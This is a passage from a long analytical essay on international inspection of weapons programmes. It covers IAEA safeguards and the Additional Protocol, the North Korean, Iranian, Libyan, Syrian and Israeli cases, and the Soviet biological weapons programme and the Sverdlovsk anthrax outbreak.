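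The freeze kept the known plutonium plants idle for eight years. In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret, and the oil deliveries soon stopped. North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras, expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. It extracted plutonium from the stored fuel rods and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Inspectors returned from 2007 to 2009 to monitor another shutdown. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return to North Korea among the agency's tasks.

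North Korea fits the first steps of the argument that secrecy leads to inspection. Inspectors exposed a gap in its declaration, and outsiders demanded access. But a bargain over other plants followed, and the inspectors' access lasted only as long as the bargain. It is hard to say whether a tougher demand in 1993 would have worked better, since North Korea had already shown it was prepared to leave the treaty.

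The case also set a precedent for how an international inspectorate could use national intelligence. The IAEA found the discrepancy through its own samples and used the American images mainly to decide where to look next. Board members who distrusted American intelligence still had the laboratory results to consider. Unlike UNSCOM, the agency also relied on its own employees. But governments choose what intelligence to pass on, so an inspectorate that relies on them will tend to learn more about their enemies than their friends. Commercial satellites have since made the IAEA less dependent on governments. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025.

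### From Programme 93+2 to the Additional Protocol

At the end of 1993 the IAEA began a general reform of safeguards, called Programme 93+2 because it was meant to take two years from 1993. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory, the rules on when and how states had to report a facility's design had already changed in 1992. Previously a state could wait until about six months before nuclear material arrived, when the plant might be nearly finished. The IAEA now asked for the information as soon as the state decided to build.

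The agency divided the rest of the reform into two parts. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* explains that the first part needed no new legal authority. It included early design information, satellite images, and environmental sampling at places inspectors could already visit. DFAT adds unannounced inspections. The agency also began to assess each country's nuclear activities as a whole, so that an unusual purchase by one laboratory could prompt questions at another. The Board endorsed these measures in 1995.

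The second part, which became the Additional Protocol, gave the IAEA information about and access to every stage of a state's nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste. This went beyond the material and facilities that states had agreed to report. A committee of the Board negotiated the model text in 1996 and 1997. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010) says the talks went quickly because the IAEA's staff had prepared a fairly complete draft. The Board approved the text in May 1997, and Australia signed the first Protocol that September.

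Countries with large civil nuclear industries worried about the cost of the extra reporting and about trade secrets, and some had constitutional limits on searches of private property. They also disliked taking on a burden that the nuclear-armed states, some of which were their commercial competitors, would largely avoid. The final text therefore restricts what inspectors can do at places the state has not declared. If a state cannot provide access to such a place, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the agency's questions in another way, for example by letting inspectors visit a neighbouring site.

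Lawyers still disagree about how much of this authority was new. The IAEA holds that the older agreement already gave it the right and the duty to check completeness, and that the Protocol added better tools. Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a post on a legal blog, disputes this. It quotes Brookhaven's history, which found that governments barely debated the question during the talks because they either wanted explicit new authority or assumed that they needed it. If the critics are right, a state can prevent the IAEA from looking for undeclared material by not signing a Protocol. The early cases favour the agency's reading, because the Board asked it to check the completeness of South Africa's and North Korea's declarations years before the Protocol existed, when it had only the older agreement to rely on.

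The discoveries in Iraq probably caused this reform. Work on it began within months of them, and the new rights covered the kind of place that Iraq had used, such as uninspected buildings on a declared site. The end of the Cold War may have made agreement easier, but it would not explain why governments chose these particular measures.

### The Protocol's tools

A state with a Protocol first submits an expanded declaration. This covers research related to producing nuclear fuel, and places with no nuclear material, such as workshops that make parts for enrichment centrifuges. It also includes plans for the next ten years, mines, exports of specialised equipment, and a description of each building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can compare the entries. If a workshop reported making parts for 1,000 centrifuges and the country's only enrichment plant had 600, they would ask about the other 400.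 DFAT complains that the Protocol's equipment list had fallen behind the one that exporting countries use. It also objects that states do not have to report exports they have refused, although a refused order might reveal what a country is trying to build.

Inspectors can follow up with what the Protocol calls complementary access. If they are already at a declared nuclear site for an inspection or to check a facility's design, they can go anywhere on the site with two hours' notice, or sometimes less. Otherwise they have to give at least 24 hours' notice. They can visit certain declared places, such as mines, without a specific suspicion. Elsewhere they need a question or an inconsistency to resolve, and they normally have to let the state explain it first. The Protocol also forbids the IAEA from checking the expanded declaration "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors can't routinely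 visit every place on the list.

These rights fall well short of those inspectors had in Iraq, but inspectors can use them without accusing anyone. DFAT suggests that the longer the IAEA went without a special inspection, the more a new request would have looked like an accusation, which made the agency more reluctant to request one. NTI (2021), a nuclear security non-profit, notes that states also agree to give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Otherwise, a government could delay a visit arranged at 24 hours' notice by processing the visa slowly.

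At a place the state has not declared, inspectors mainly use environmental sampling, which can include soil as well as wiped surfaces. According to DFAT, outsiders first learned of uranium enrichment in Iraq this way, from particles on the clothing of hostages Iraq had held. If the samples are inconclusive, inspectors can use radiation detectors and other methods that the state agrees to. They can take samples across a wide area only after the Board has approved the technique.

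The Protocol's negotiators thought that a state could not remove traces of nuclear material in a day. Iraq's scientists managed it at Rashdiya, but only with major demolition. A day's notice is a more serious weakness when the evidence is a document or computer file. DFAT concedes that inspectors might miss some work on weapon design for this reason, but argues that shorter notice would not help much unless they already knew where to look.

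A state can ask for managed access to protect trade secrets, physical security, or information that would help someone else build a bomb. At an enrichment plant, for example, the operator might cover the centrifuges and lead inspectors along an agreed route while still letting them take samples. Under the Protocol, these arrangements must not prevent the agency from obtaining credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. If the host covers so much that inspectors cannot get this assurance, the agency still does not know whether undeclared material or activity is present.

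The IAEA also reads scientific papers, trade records and news reports, and it can do this even for countries that have no Protocol. In 2004 it found publications by current and former Egyptian nuclear officials that pointed to work Egypt had never reported. Egypt then acknowledged its reporting failures, and inspectors investigated under the older agreement.

### What the Protocol has uncovered

The clearest success came from South Korea in 2004. While preparing its first expanded declaration, the government told the IAEA that scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had produced only about 200 milligrams, but had enriched some of it to 77%, close to the level used in weapons. The government also acknowledged that scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s. Ordinary inspections had missed this work, which came to light because South Korea had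 to make a fuller declaration that inspectors could then check.

The Protocol has also helped inspectors investigate a country that was unwilling to admit undeclared work. Iran was applying it provisionally when inspectors found the uranium particles at its undeclared sites. In June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had not cooperated fully over undeclared material and activities (IAEA, 2026).

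DFAT points out that the major violations between 1997 and about 2008 were by Libya, Iran and probably Syria, none of which had a Protocol in force. The Protocol may have deterred other states from cheating, but states that planned to cheat probably declined to join. So it is only weak evidence that the Protocol works if no large programme is known in a state that has accepted it.

The number of states that the IAEA has cleared of undeclared material has hardly grown in recent years. At the end of 2022, it had cleared 74 states and was still evaluating 60, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). For 2025, the figures were 75 and 63, according to the EU diplomatic service's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (EEAS, 2026). Clearance depends on continued access. The agency could not clear Ukraine because the war kept inspectors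 from verifying some declared material, although they saw no sign that Ukraine was misusing declared material.

### The states that stay outside

According to the IAEA, 144 states had a Protocol in force by 30 June 2025. Guinea and Somalia joined them in 2026, which would bring the total to 146 if nothing else has changed. The total includes India and the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, whose Protocols differ considerably from the model. Because these six states may keep nuclear material outside safeguards, their Protocols are not meant to search for undeclared work.

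At the end of 2024, 47 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Many have little or no nuclear industry, but the group also included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Syria, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that Algeria signed a Protocol in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024. Iran suspended provisional application of its Protocol in 2021.

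Some of these states have reasons that do not imply a secret weapons program. Brazil wants to protect the design of its centrifuges and its plans for a nuclear-powered submarine, and it objects to new duties while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. Brazil and Argentina also inspect each other through a joint agency they created in 1991. Egypt refuses stricter inspections while Israel remains outside the NPT. An outsider cannot easily tell such objections from excuses, since a state with something to hide could give the same reasons.

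Safeguards also have a gap in states with very little nuclear material. Many of these states have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual reporting and inspection. In 2005 the Board decided the original version was a weakness and approved a stricter one, but at the end of 2024 the IAEA still counted 15 states with the old text. Saudi Arabia gave up its small quantities protocol in 2024, which allowed fuller inspections under its existing agreement, though it still had no Additional Protocol.

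Because the Protocol is voluntary, other governments can press a holdout to sign mainly by withholding something it wants. DFAT proposed that exporters require a Protocol before supplying any nuclear goods. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates the export rules of the main supplier countries, adopted a narrower version that covered enrichment and reprocessing technology. The group also made an exception for states with an approved regional inspection system, which allowed Argentina and Brazil to qualify without signing.

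## Iran, Libya, Syria and Israel: four outcomes of exposure

Iran has twice applied the Additional Protocol without ratifying it, and both times it stopped when a wider bargain with other governments collapsed. Outsiders also exposed hidden nuclear programmes in Libya, Syria and Israel. Libya handed over its equipment. Syria allowed inspectors one visit to the site of its bombed reactor. Israel showed American scientists around its reactor during the 1960s but still became a nuclear power.

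### Natanz and the first bargain with Iran

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington about two secret sites, including a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz that American intelligence had probably already found. When the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited Natanz in February 2003, he saw about 160 assembled centrifuges and underground halls meant for about 50,000.

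Iran had not necessarily broken its safeguards agreement by building Natanz in secret, because it still followed the old rule on when to report new plants. The clearer breaches involved uranium that Iran imported from China in 1991 and never reported. Iranian scientists used some of it to test centrifuges at a Tehran workshop called Kalaye Electric. Iran denied this and kept inspectors from taking samples there until August 2003, after it had renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium.

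In September 2003 the IAEA's Board gave Iran until the end of October to disclose everything. The United States, whose army had just occupied neighbouring Iraq, wanted to take the matter to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany offered Iran a way to avoid that, with talks on trade and technology to follow. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and apply the Additional Protocol. It applied the Protocol from December 2003 to February 2006, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), but never brought it into force.

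Inspectors used this period to visit workshops and parts of the Parchin military complex. They reached another suspected site, Lavisan-Shian, only after Iran had razed its buildings. Iran halted its organised work on weapon design in 2003. American intelligence agencies judged in a 2007 estimate that it did so mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed exposure of its nuclear work. If they were right, exposure restrained the programme even where inspectors found little.

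The talks failed over whether Iran could enrich uranium at all. Iran restarted part of its nuclear fuel work in August 2005, the IAEA Board reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, and within days Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The threat of referral had helped inspectors win wider access, but once Iran was referred, it had less to lose by ending that access. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and then imposed several rounds of sanctions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

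### Fordow and the 2015 deal

In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant, probably because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence agencies had been watching it for some time. The plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb.

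The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said such sites were built underground because of the threat of American and Israeli attack. The threat was real, but a government that wanted a secret weapons plant would also have built it inside a mountain.

Inspectors entered Fordow about a month after the announcement and kept visiting it under the ordinary safeguards agreement until June 2025. They had similar access to Natanz from 2003. Exposure therefore brought lasting inspection of the plants that outsiders had revealed, but inspectors had much more trouble keeping the right to look for others.

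Negotiations to restore that wider access did not succeed until almost six years after the Fordow announcement. American and European sanctions sharply reduced Iran's oil exports from 2012, and in 2013 Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get sanctions lifted. The United States also became willing to accept some enrichment in Iran. In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

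The deal limited Iran to uranium enriched to 3.67%, a level suited to power stations, and to a stock of 300 kilograms. The percentage mattered because the more enriched uranium is, the fewer atoms a plant still has to remove to reach weapons grade, around 90%. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. To reach 3.67%, a plant has to remove roughly 810 of the other 993. At 60%, only about five of the 993 remain, and removing four of them brings the uranium to weapons grade. American officials calculated that under the limits Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, compared with two or three months before the deal.

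Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again and to let the IAEA monitor stages of production that safeguards do not normally cover. Inspectors would track uranium concentrate from the mills for 25 years and the manufacture of key centrifuge parts for 20. To equip a hidden plant, Iran would have had to divert material that inspectors were monitoring or build a second supply chain in secret.

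A separate timetable covered suspicious places that Iran had not declared. The IAEA would first ask for an explanation and, if the answer was inadequate, request access. Iran and the agency then had 14 days from the request to agree on a visit or another way to settle the question. If they failed, a commission of the deal's participants had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to comply. The commission had eight members, including Iran and the European Union, and needed only five votes to decide, so the United States and its European partners could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

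Critics of the deal objected that 24 days gave Iran time to clean a site. The Kalaye Electric case suggests that work with uranium would still be detectable, since particles there survived months of delay and a renovation. The objection was stronger for computer modelling or tests of conventional explosives, which may leave no radioactive trace.

Any participant that accused Iran of a serious breach could start a process that restored the old UN sanctions within thirty days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. Iraq's sanctions relief, by contrast, had depended on a final Council decision that the United States or Britain could block indefinitely. Iran got most of its relief in January 2016, once inspectors had confirmed its first steps.

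### How the deal came apart

The IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was within the deal's main nuclear limits. President Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and conduct in the region. Iran kept to the limits for about another year before it began to exceed them.

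Israeli agents stole a large archive of Iranian nuclear records from a Tehran warehouse. The records helped lead inspectors to the undeclared sites where they found uranium particles in 2019 and 2020. Iran resisted some of these visits for months in 2020. The IAEA sought access under the Additional Protocol rather than the nuclear deal's 24-day timetable. By then Iran was getting much less of the economic relief it had bargained for.

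In December 2020, after the assassination of Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist, the Iranian parliament ordered the government to cut back inspections unless sanctions eased. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Protocol and the rule that required it to report new plants early. Since that month, the IAEA has not been inside the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. It could still count the centrifuges at declared plants, but it no longer knew how many others Iran had made.

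Iran used the remaining monitoring as a bargaining tool. It left some cameras running but kept the recordings, and in September 2021 Western governments dropped a planned rebuke after Iran agreed to prolong part of this arrangement, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. When the IAEA Board criticised Iran in June 2022, Iran removed cameras. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) notes that by May 2025 the IAEA acknowledged it had lost continuity of knowledge.

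Ordinary inspections of declared uranium continued throughout. Just before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which the IAEA had verified 432.9 kilograms. By the agency's standard, that was enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency knew a good deal about the most dangerous material but could not rule out a secret site for processing it.

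### The strikes and the second war

On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance over the undeclared sites, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day (Al-Monitor, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States attacked three facilities on 22 June.

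IAEA inspectors were in Iran when the attacks started. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, they moved to a UN compound in Tehran and later left the country. A think tank estimated that the strikes destroyed or disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). Nobody outside Iran could establish what had happened to all the enriched uranium.

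Iran restored some access that autumn. In July it had passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, but in September its foreign minister and Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. By 19 November, inspectors had visited many of the facilities that the strikes had not hit, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025), but Iran still kept them out of the bombed sites.

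Diplomacy around the inspections was failing at the same time. Britain, France and Germany had started the process for restoring UN sanctions, which came back into force in late September. On 20 November the Board demanded information about Iran's uranium, and that same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Satellites could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels and Iran refused, citing the earlier attacks and continuing threats. Grossi attended indirect talks between American and Iranian negotiators in Geneva on 26 February. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped once more.

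Inspectors returned in early June, but only to the Russian-fuelled nuclear power station at Bushehr. On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that the 2025 finding could not go to the Council without this further resolution. Russia and China voted against it and can veto any action by the Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

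In a confidential report of 13 November, the IAEA said it still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Six days later Grossi told the Board that his inspectors had worked only at Bushehr in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning to the bombed sites.

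Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. But Iran told the IAEA in November that monitoring could not resume while the United States threatened further attacks, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Eslami said later that month that the agency could not demand access while it refused to condemn the strikes. Grossi had said on the first day of the bombing that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and had cited resolutions calling such attacks violations of international law, but Iran wanted an explicit condemnation.

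### Libya gives up its equipment

Libya bought centrifuges and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer. In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq was about to begin, Libyan officials approached Britain about giving up their unconventional weapons. That October, Western governments diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts. American and British experts visited Libyan weapons sites later that month, and on 19 December Libya publicly renounced its programmes.

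Officials in Washington credited the Iraq war and the intercepted ship. Others who had dealt with Libya pointed out that its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had been looking for a way out of sanctions since the 1990s. The order of events partly supports both accounts, because Libya opened the talks before the interception but admitted the experts only after it.

ElBaradei visited Libya before the end of December, and the government began to act as though an Additional Protocol were in force. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew out the bomb design and some of the most sensitive equipment, and a ship collected much of the rest in March. The IAEA Board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement, but it praised Libya's cooperation and reported the breach to the Security Council for information only. In 2008 the IAEA moved Libya to routine inspection. By then the United States had lifted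 most of its sanctions and restored diplomatic relations.

Libya is the clearest success among the four cases. Intelligence agencies had uncovered the purchases, Libya stood to gain a specific reward, and inspectors verified that the programme had ended. Gaddafi's fall in 2011 changed how other governments saw the bargain. After his forces attacked an uprising, NATO aircraft intervened in the civil war, and rebels captured and killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry said that year that the deal had been a way to disarm Libya before invading it.

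Libya's nuclear past was not the reason NATO intervened, and keeping the programme might not have saved Gaddafi, because Libya had been years from a working bomb. But a leader deciding whether to disarm has to consider disputes that may arise much later. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that Libya's collapse still shapes the incentives of governments that might seek nuclear weapons.

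### Syria's bombed reactor

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in Deir al-Zour, in eastern Syria. The United States announced the following April that the building had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. The IAEA had not known about the site and had no chance to inspect it intact. Syria cleared the rubble, put up a new building and described the old one as a non-nuclear military facility.

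IAEA inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, which Syria attributed to Israeli munitions. The agency thought this unlikely. Syria refused a second visit and kept inspectors away from three other places that might have been connected, but the IAEA never requested a special inspection. In June 2011, as civil war was beginning in Syria, the agency's Board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

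In the seventeen years after the strike, exposure led to only one inspection visit. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new government opened the suspected sites to inspectors. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past* (2026) reports that inspectors watched the buried reactor being excavated and visited places for making and storing fuel. In July 2026 Syria declared another site, where the IAEA verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Dünya's *UAEA, Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı* breaks this down into 8,808 fuel rods weighing about 55 tonnes and 18 tonnes of scrap and waste.

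The Board closed the Syrian case by consensus on 9 September 2026, the same day it referred Iran. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a statement published by the UK Government, four Western governments expressed hope that Iran could choose a different path, "as we have seen elsewhere in the Board this week". The comparison is incomplete because Iran's leaders would be exposing their own work, while Syria's new leaders had just overthrown the people whose secrets they disclosed, as had the Romanian government that reported its predecessor's plutonium.

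### The visits to Dimona

American intelligence identified a reactor under construction near Dimona, in Israel's Negev desert, and its existence became public in December 1960. Israel was building it with French help and had once told American diplomats it was a textile plant. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion said the reactor was for peaceful purposes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not yet exist, so Israel had no general duty to admit inspectors.

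Two American scientists visited Dimona in May 1961, and another pair got a hurried tour the following year. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned Israel that American support could suffer without reliable information about the site, and he asked for visits twice a year. Israel agreed to visits but allowed only about one a year, each lasting roughly a day and largely on Israel's terms. The Americans could not take the samples and measurements that IAEA inspectors would later rely on.

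Visitors looked for a plant that could separate plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and reported finding none. But the site had one, on several underground levels beneath an ordinary-looking building. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, revealed it with photographs in 1986 and said workers had walled off the lifts before the visits. Israel probably assembled its first crude nuclear devices on the eve of the 1967 war, while the visits were still going on.

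The American visits to Dimona may have been worse for other countries than no visits at all. The United States reassured Egypt, Israel's main rival, about Dimona based on tours that could not have justified that reassurance. The IAEA's inspectors at Tuwaitha also missed hidden work nearby, but they were applying weak rules, while the Americans at Dimona were guests of a friendly government.

The arrangement ended in 1969, when President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding that was never published. Israel apparently promised not to test or announce a weapon, and the United States stopped pressing Israel and accepted the programme it had set out to prevent. There were no visits after July of that year.

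### Why the outcomes differed

The United States had more influence over Israel than it ever had over Iran or Syria, because Israel wanted American aircraft and diplomatic protection. But the United States also wanted a secure ally, so it was unwilling to use that influence fully. Successive administrations sold Israel missiles, tanks and combat aircraft during the years of the visits, and each sale made threats to withdraw support less believable.

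Iran's case shows that support from powerful states can change over time. Russia and China voted for UN sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, and those sanctions were among the measures Iran later bargained to remove. In 2026 both opposed even reporting Iran to the Security Council. The evidence of undeclared work had grown in the meantime, so it cannot explain why the pressure weakened. Relations between the great powers are a more likely explanation.

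Vulnerability had mixed effects. Libya was isolated and needed foreign investment, so it valued sanctions relief, and Gaddafi apparently believed that disarming would make him safer. Iran was vulnerable in 2003 and again when sanctions cut its oil income after 2012, and it made concessions both times. It was weaker still after the strikes of 2025 but conceded much less. A government under threat has a reason to open up to inspection only if it expects the threat to recede afterwards, and by 2026 Iran had twice been attacked near the time of a scheduled inspection or a round of talks.

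Libya and Iran also made their largest concessions when the other side offered something specific in return. Syria received no comparable offer. To cooperate, Assad would have had to admit to a serious breach, with little prospect of reward and some risk of sanctions. After Israel destroyed the reactor, cooperating would mostly have incriminated him.

### Force and openness

Iranian officials argue that their country was punished for its openness. In Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iranian state media, the ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, says that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect. Israel and the United States bombed plants that Iran had declared and inspectors had visited for years. They did so while inspectors were in the country, beginning on the day a new plant was due for its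 first inspection. Iran also says that inspectors' findings could help an enemy choose targets.

That last worry has some basis, given how American intelligence used inspection teams in Iraq. But exiles and foreign intelligence agencies had exposed Natanz and Fordow before the IAEA saw them, so inspections did not reveal their locations. The timing of the Isfahan declaration is also only weak evidence that disclosure provoked the attack, because Israel must have planned a campaign of that size well before Iran declared the plant, and Iran made the declaration on the day the Board censured it.

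The opposing argument is that concealment led to the attack on Iran. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a Jewish Press editorial, calls transparency the surest protection against attack and attributes the strikes to Iran's stockpile and its refusal to account for it. The editorial gets the order of events wrong. Inspectors had verified nearly all the near-weapons-grade uranium before the bombing, and Iran withheld an account of it afterwards. The argument would be stronger if it started with the uranium particles that Iran never explained and the centrifuge workshops it closed to inspectors in 2021. Governments that feared a secret enrichment plant had no way to check whether one existed.

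Neither argument fits the choice of targets very well. The main enrichment plants were open to inspection, and they were dangerous because of their known capacity, which inspectors had measured. Concealment made it harder to believe that Iran would use this capacity peacefully. No one bombed Iran during its most open period, from 2016 to 2018, but the United States reimposed sanctions at the end of it for reasons that had little to do with inspectors' access. An Iranian leader could reasonably conclude that more openness would not have been enough, though nobody can know what Israel would have done if Iran had kept the Protocol in force and explained the particles.

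Force achieved some of what inspection could not. Syria never finished its reactor, and Iran lost most of its known centrifuges in twelve days. But the strikes did not establish what else either country had. Syria's reactor fuel stayed hidden for almost nineteen years after the strike, until a new government revealed it. Some of Iran's uranium may be under rubble, and some may have left in the vehicles at Isfahan. Chatham House points out that without inspectors, negotiators must rely on their own governments' intelligence and start without agreed facts. The 1981 raid on Osirak had a similar drawback, because it helped drive Iraq's programme into hiding.

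## Biological and chemical weapons: why similar secrecy produced different regimes

A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few other industries use. One that wants chemical or biological weapons can start with the equipment of a pesticide factory or a vaccine plant. Separate treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, and members of each treaty have cheated on a large scale. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors, but the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors regularly visit private factories.

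### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The biological treaty bans agents according to their purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to develop a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, though the bacteria are the same. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 and thought they had little military value, so it did not insist on inspections, which the Soviet Union opposed. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

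Soon after signing the treaty, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian developer of vaccines and medicines. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* puts its staff at 50,000 across 52 sites. Zilinskas, a specialist at the Monterey Institute, calls the Soviet programme the world's largest and most sophisticated of its kind. Soviet scientists spent years trying to combine genetic material from different viruses into a single organism, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a book review.

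In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory, and in March 1980 the United States asked for an explanation. The Soviet government again blamed the meat, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site.

The dispute lasted more than a decade, partly because people in the region sometimes caught anthrax from animals. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government on these weapons, found the Soviet account plausible. But two local pathologists had secretly kept tissue from the autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. After the Soviet Union broke up, Meselson led a team to the city and asked families where each victim had been in early April 1979. Most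 had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound, and livestock had died further along the same line. An international team with the right to interview witnesses could probably have worked this out in 1980, if the secret police had let them talk.

### Defectors and reciprocal visits

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. The British and American governments raised it with Soviet leaders in private. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Chronology* lists an August 1990 draft of the Soviet foreign minister's reply to a memo on the subject from James Baker, the US secretary of state. Western leaders were also negotiating with Mikhail Gorbachev about German unification and nuclear weapons, and had good reason not to embarrass him. No newspaper named Pasechnik until 1994, according to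 Zilinskas.

Private pressure did secure some access. In January 1991 American and British experts toured four Biopreparat institutes. Their hosts had prepared carefully and hid some things, but the visitors still left convinced that the institutes had done offensive work. A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. One member, Biopreparat's deputy director Kanatjan Alibekov, had believed that the United States had a secret programme too, but he saw no sign of one. He defected to the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek.

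Boris Yeltsin, who became Russia's president in 1991, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In 1992 he admitted that the American accusations were true. That September Russia, the United States and Britain issued a trilateral statement in which Russia said it had stopped all offensive work. The three governments agreed to allow visits to non-military biological sites at any time, with the right to take samples and interview staff. Western teams would go to Russia first, and Russian teams would then make comparable visits to the United States and Britain. Rules for military sites would follow.

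Western teams made their first visits to Russian sites in 1993 and early 1994. Russian teams then visited American and British sites, including a Pfizer plant in Indiana that the US Army had built during the Second World War to make biological weapons. But the three governments never agreed on how to visit military laboratories, and the visits lapsed in the mid-1990s. Western inspectors never entered Russia's main military laboratories, including the one in Sverdlovsk.

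The Soviet biological weapons programme led to only a few rounds of visits, even though it was enormous, insiders exposed it and a new government confessed. If secrecy leads to inspection, this should have been one of the best cases. One reason it wasn't is that only a few governments knew what Pasechnik had said, so there was little public demand for inspectors while the evidence was freshest. By the time Yeltsin confessed, Western governments wanted him to succeed and were reluctant to humiliate him. Russia had also inherited the Soviet veto, so the Security Council could not impose inspections on Russia as it had on Iraq.

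Reciprocity was probably the biggest obstacle. Russia, unlike Iraq, had the right to inspect Pfizer. American and British companies and defence laboratories would have to accept any inspection powers that their governments demanded in Russia.

### The verification protocol

In September 1991, a few months after a war in which coalition troops had feared Iraqi germ weapons, members of the biological treaty set up VEREX, a group of government experts, to study whether verifying the treaty everywhere was technically possible. VEREX examined 21 measures, from satellite images and surveys of scientific publications to sampling and permanent monitoring of a plant. For each one, the experts asked what it could detect, whether it could tell permitted work from banned work, what it would cost and which secrets it might expose.

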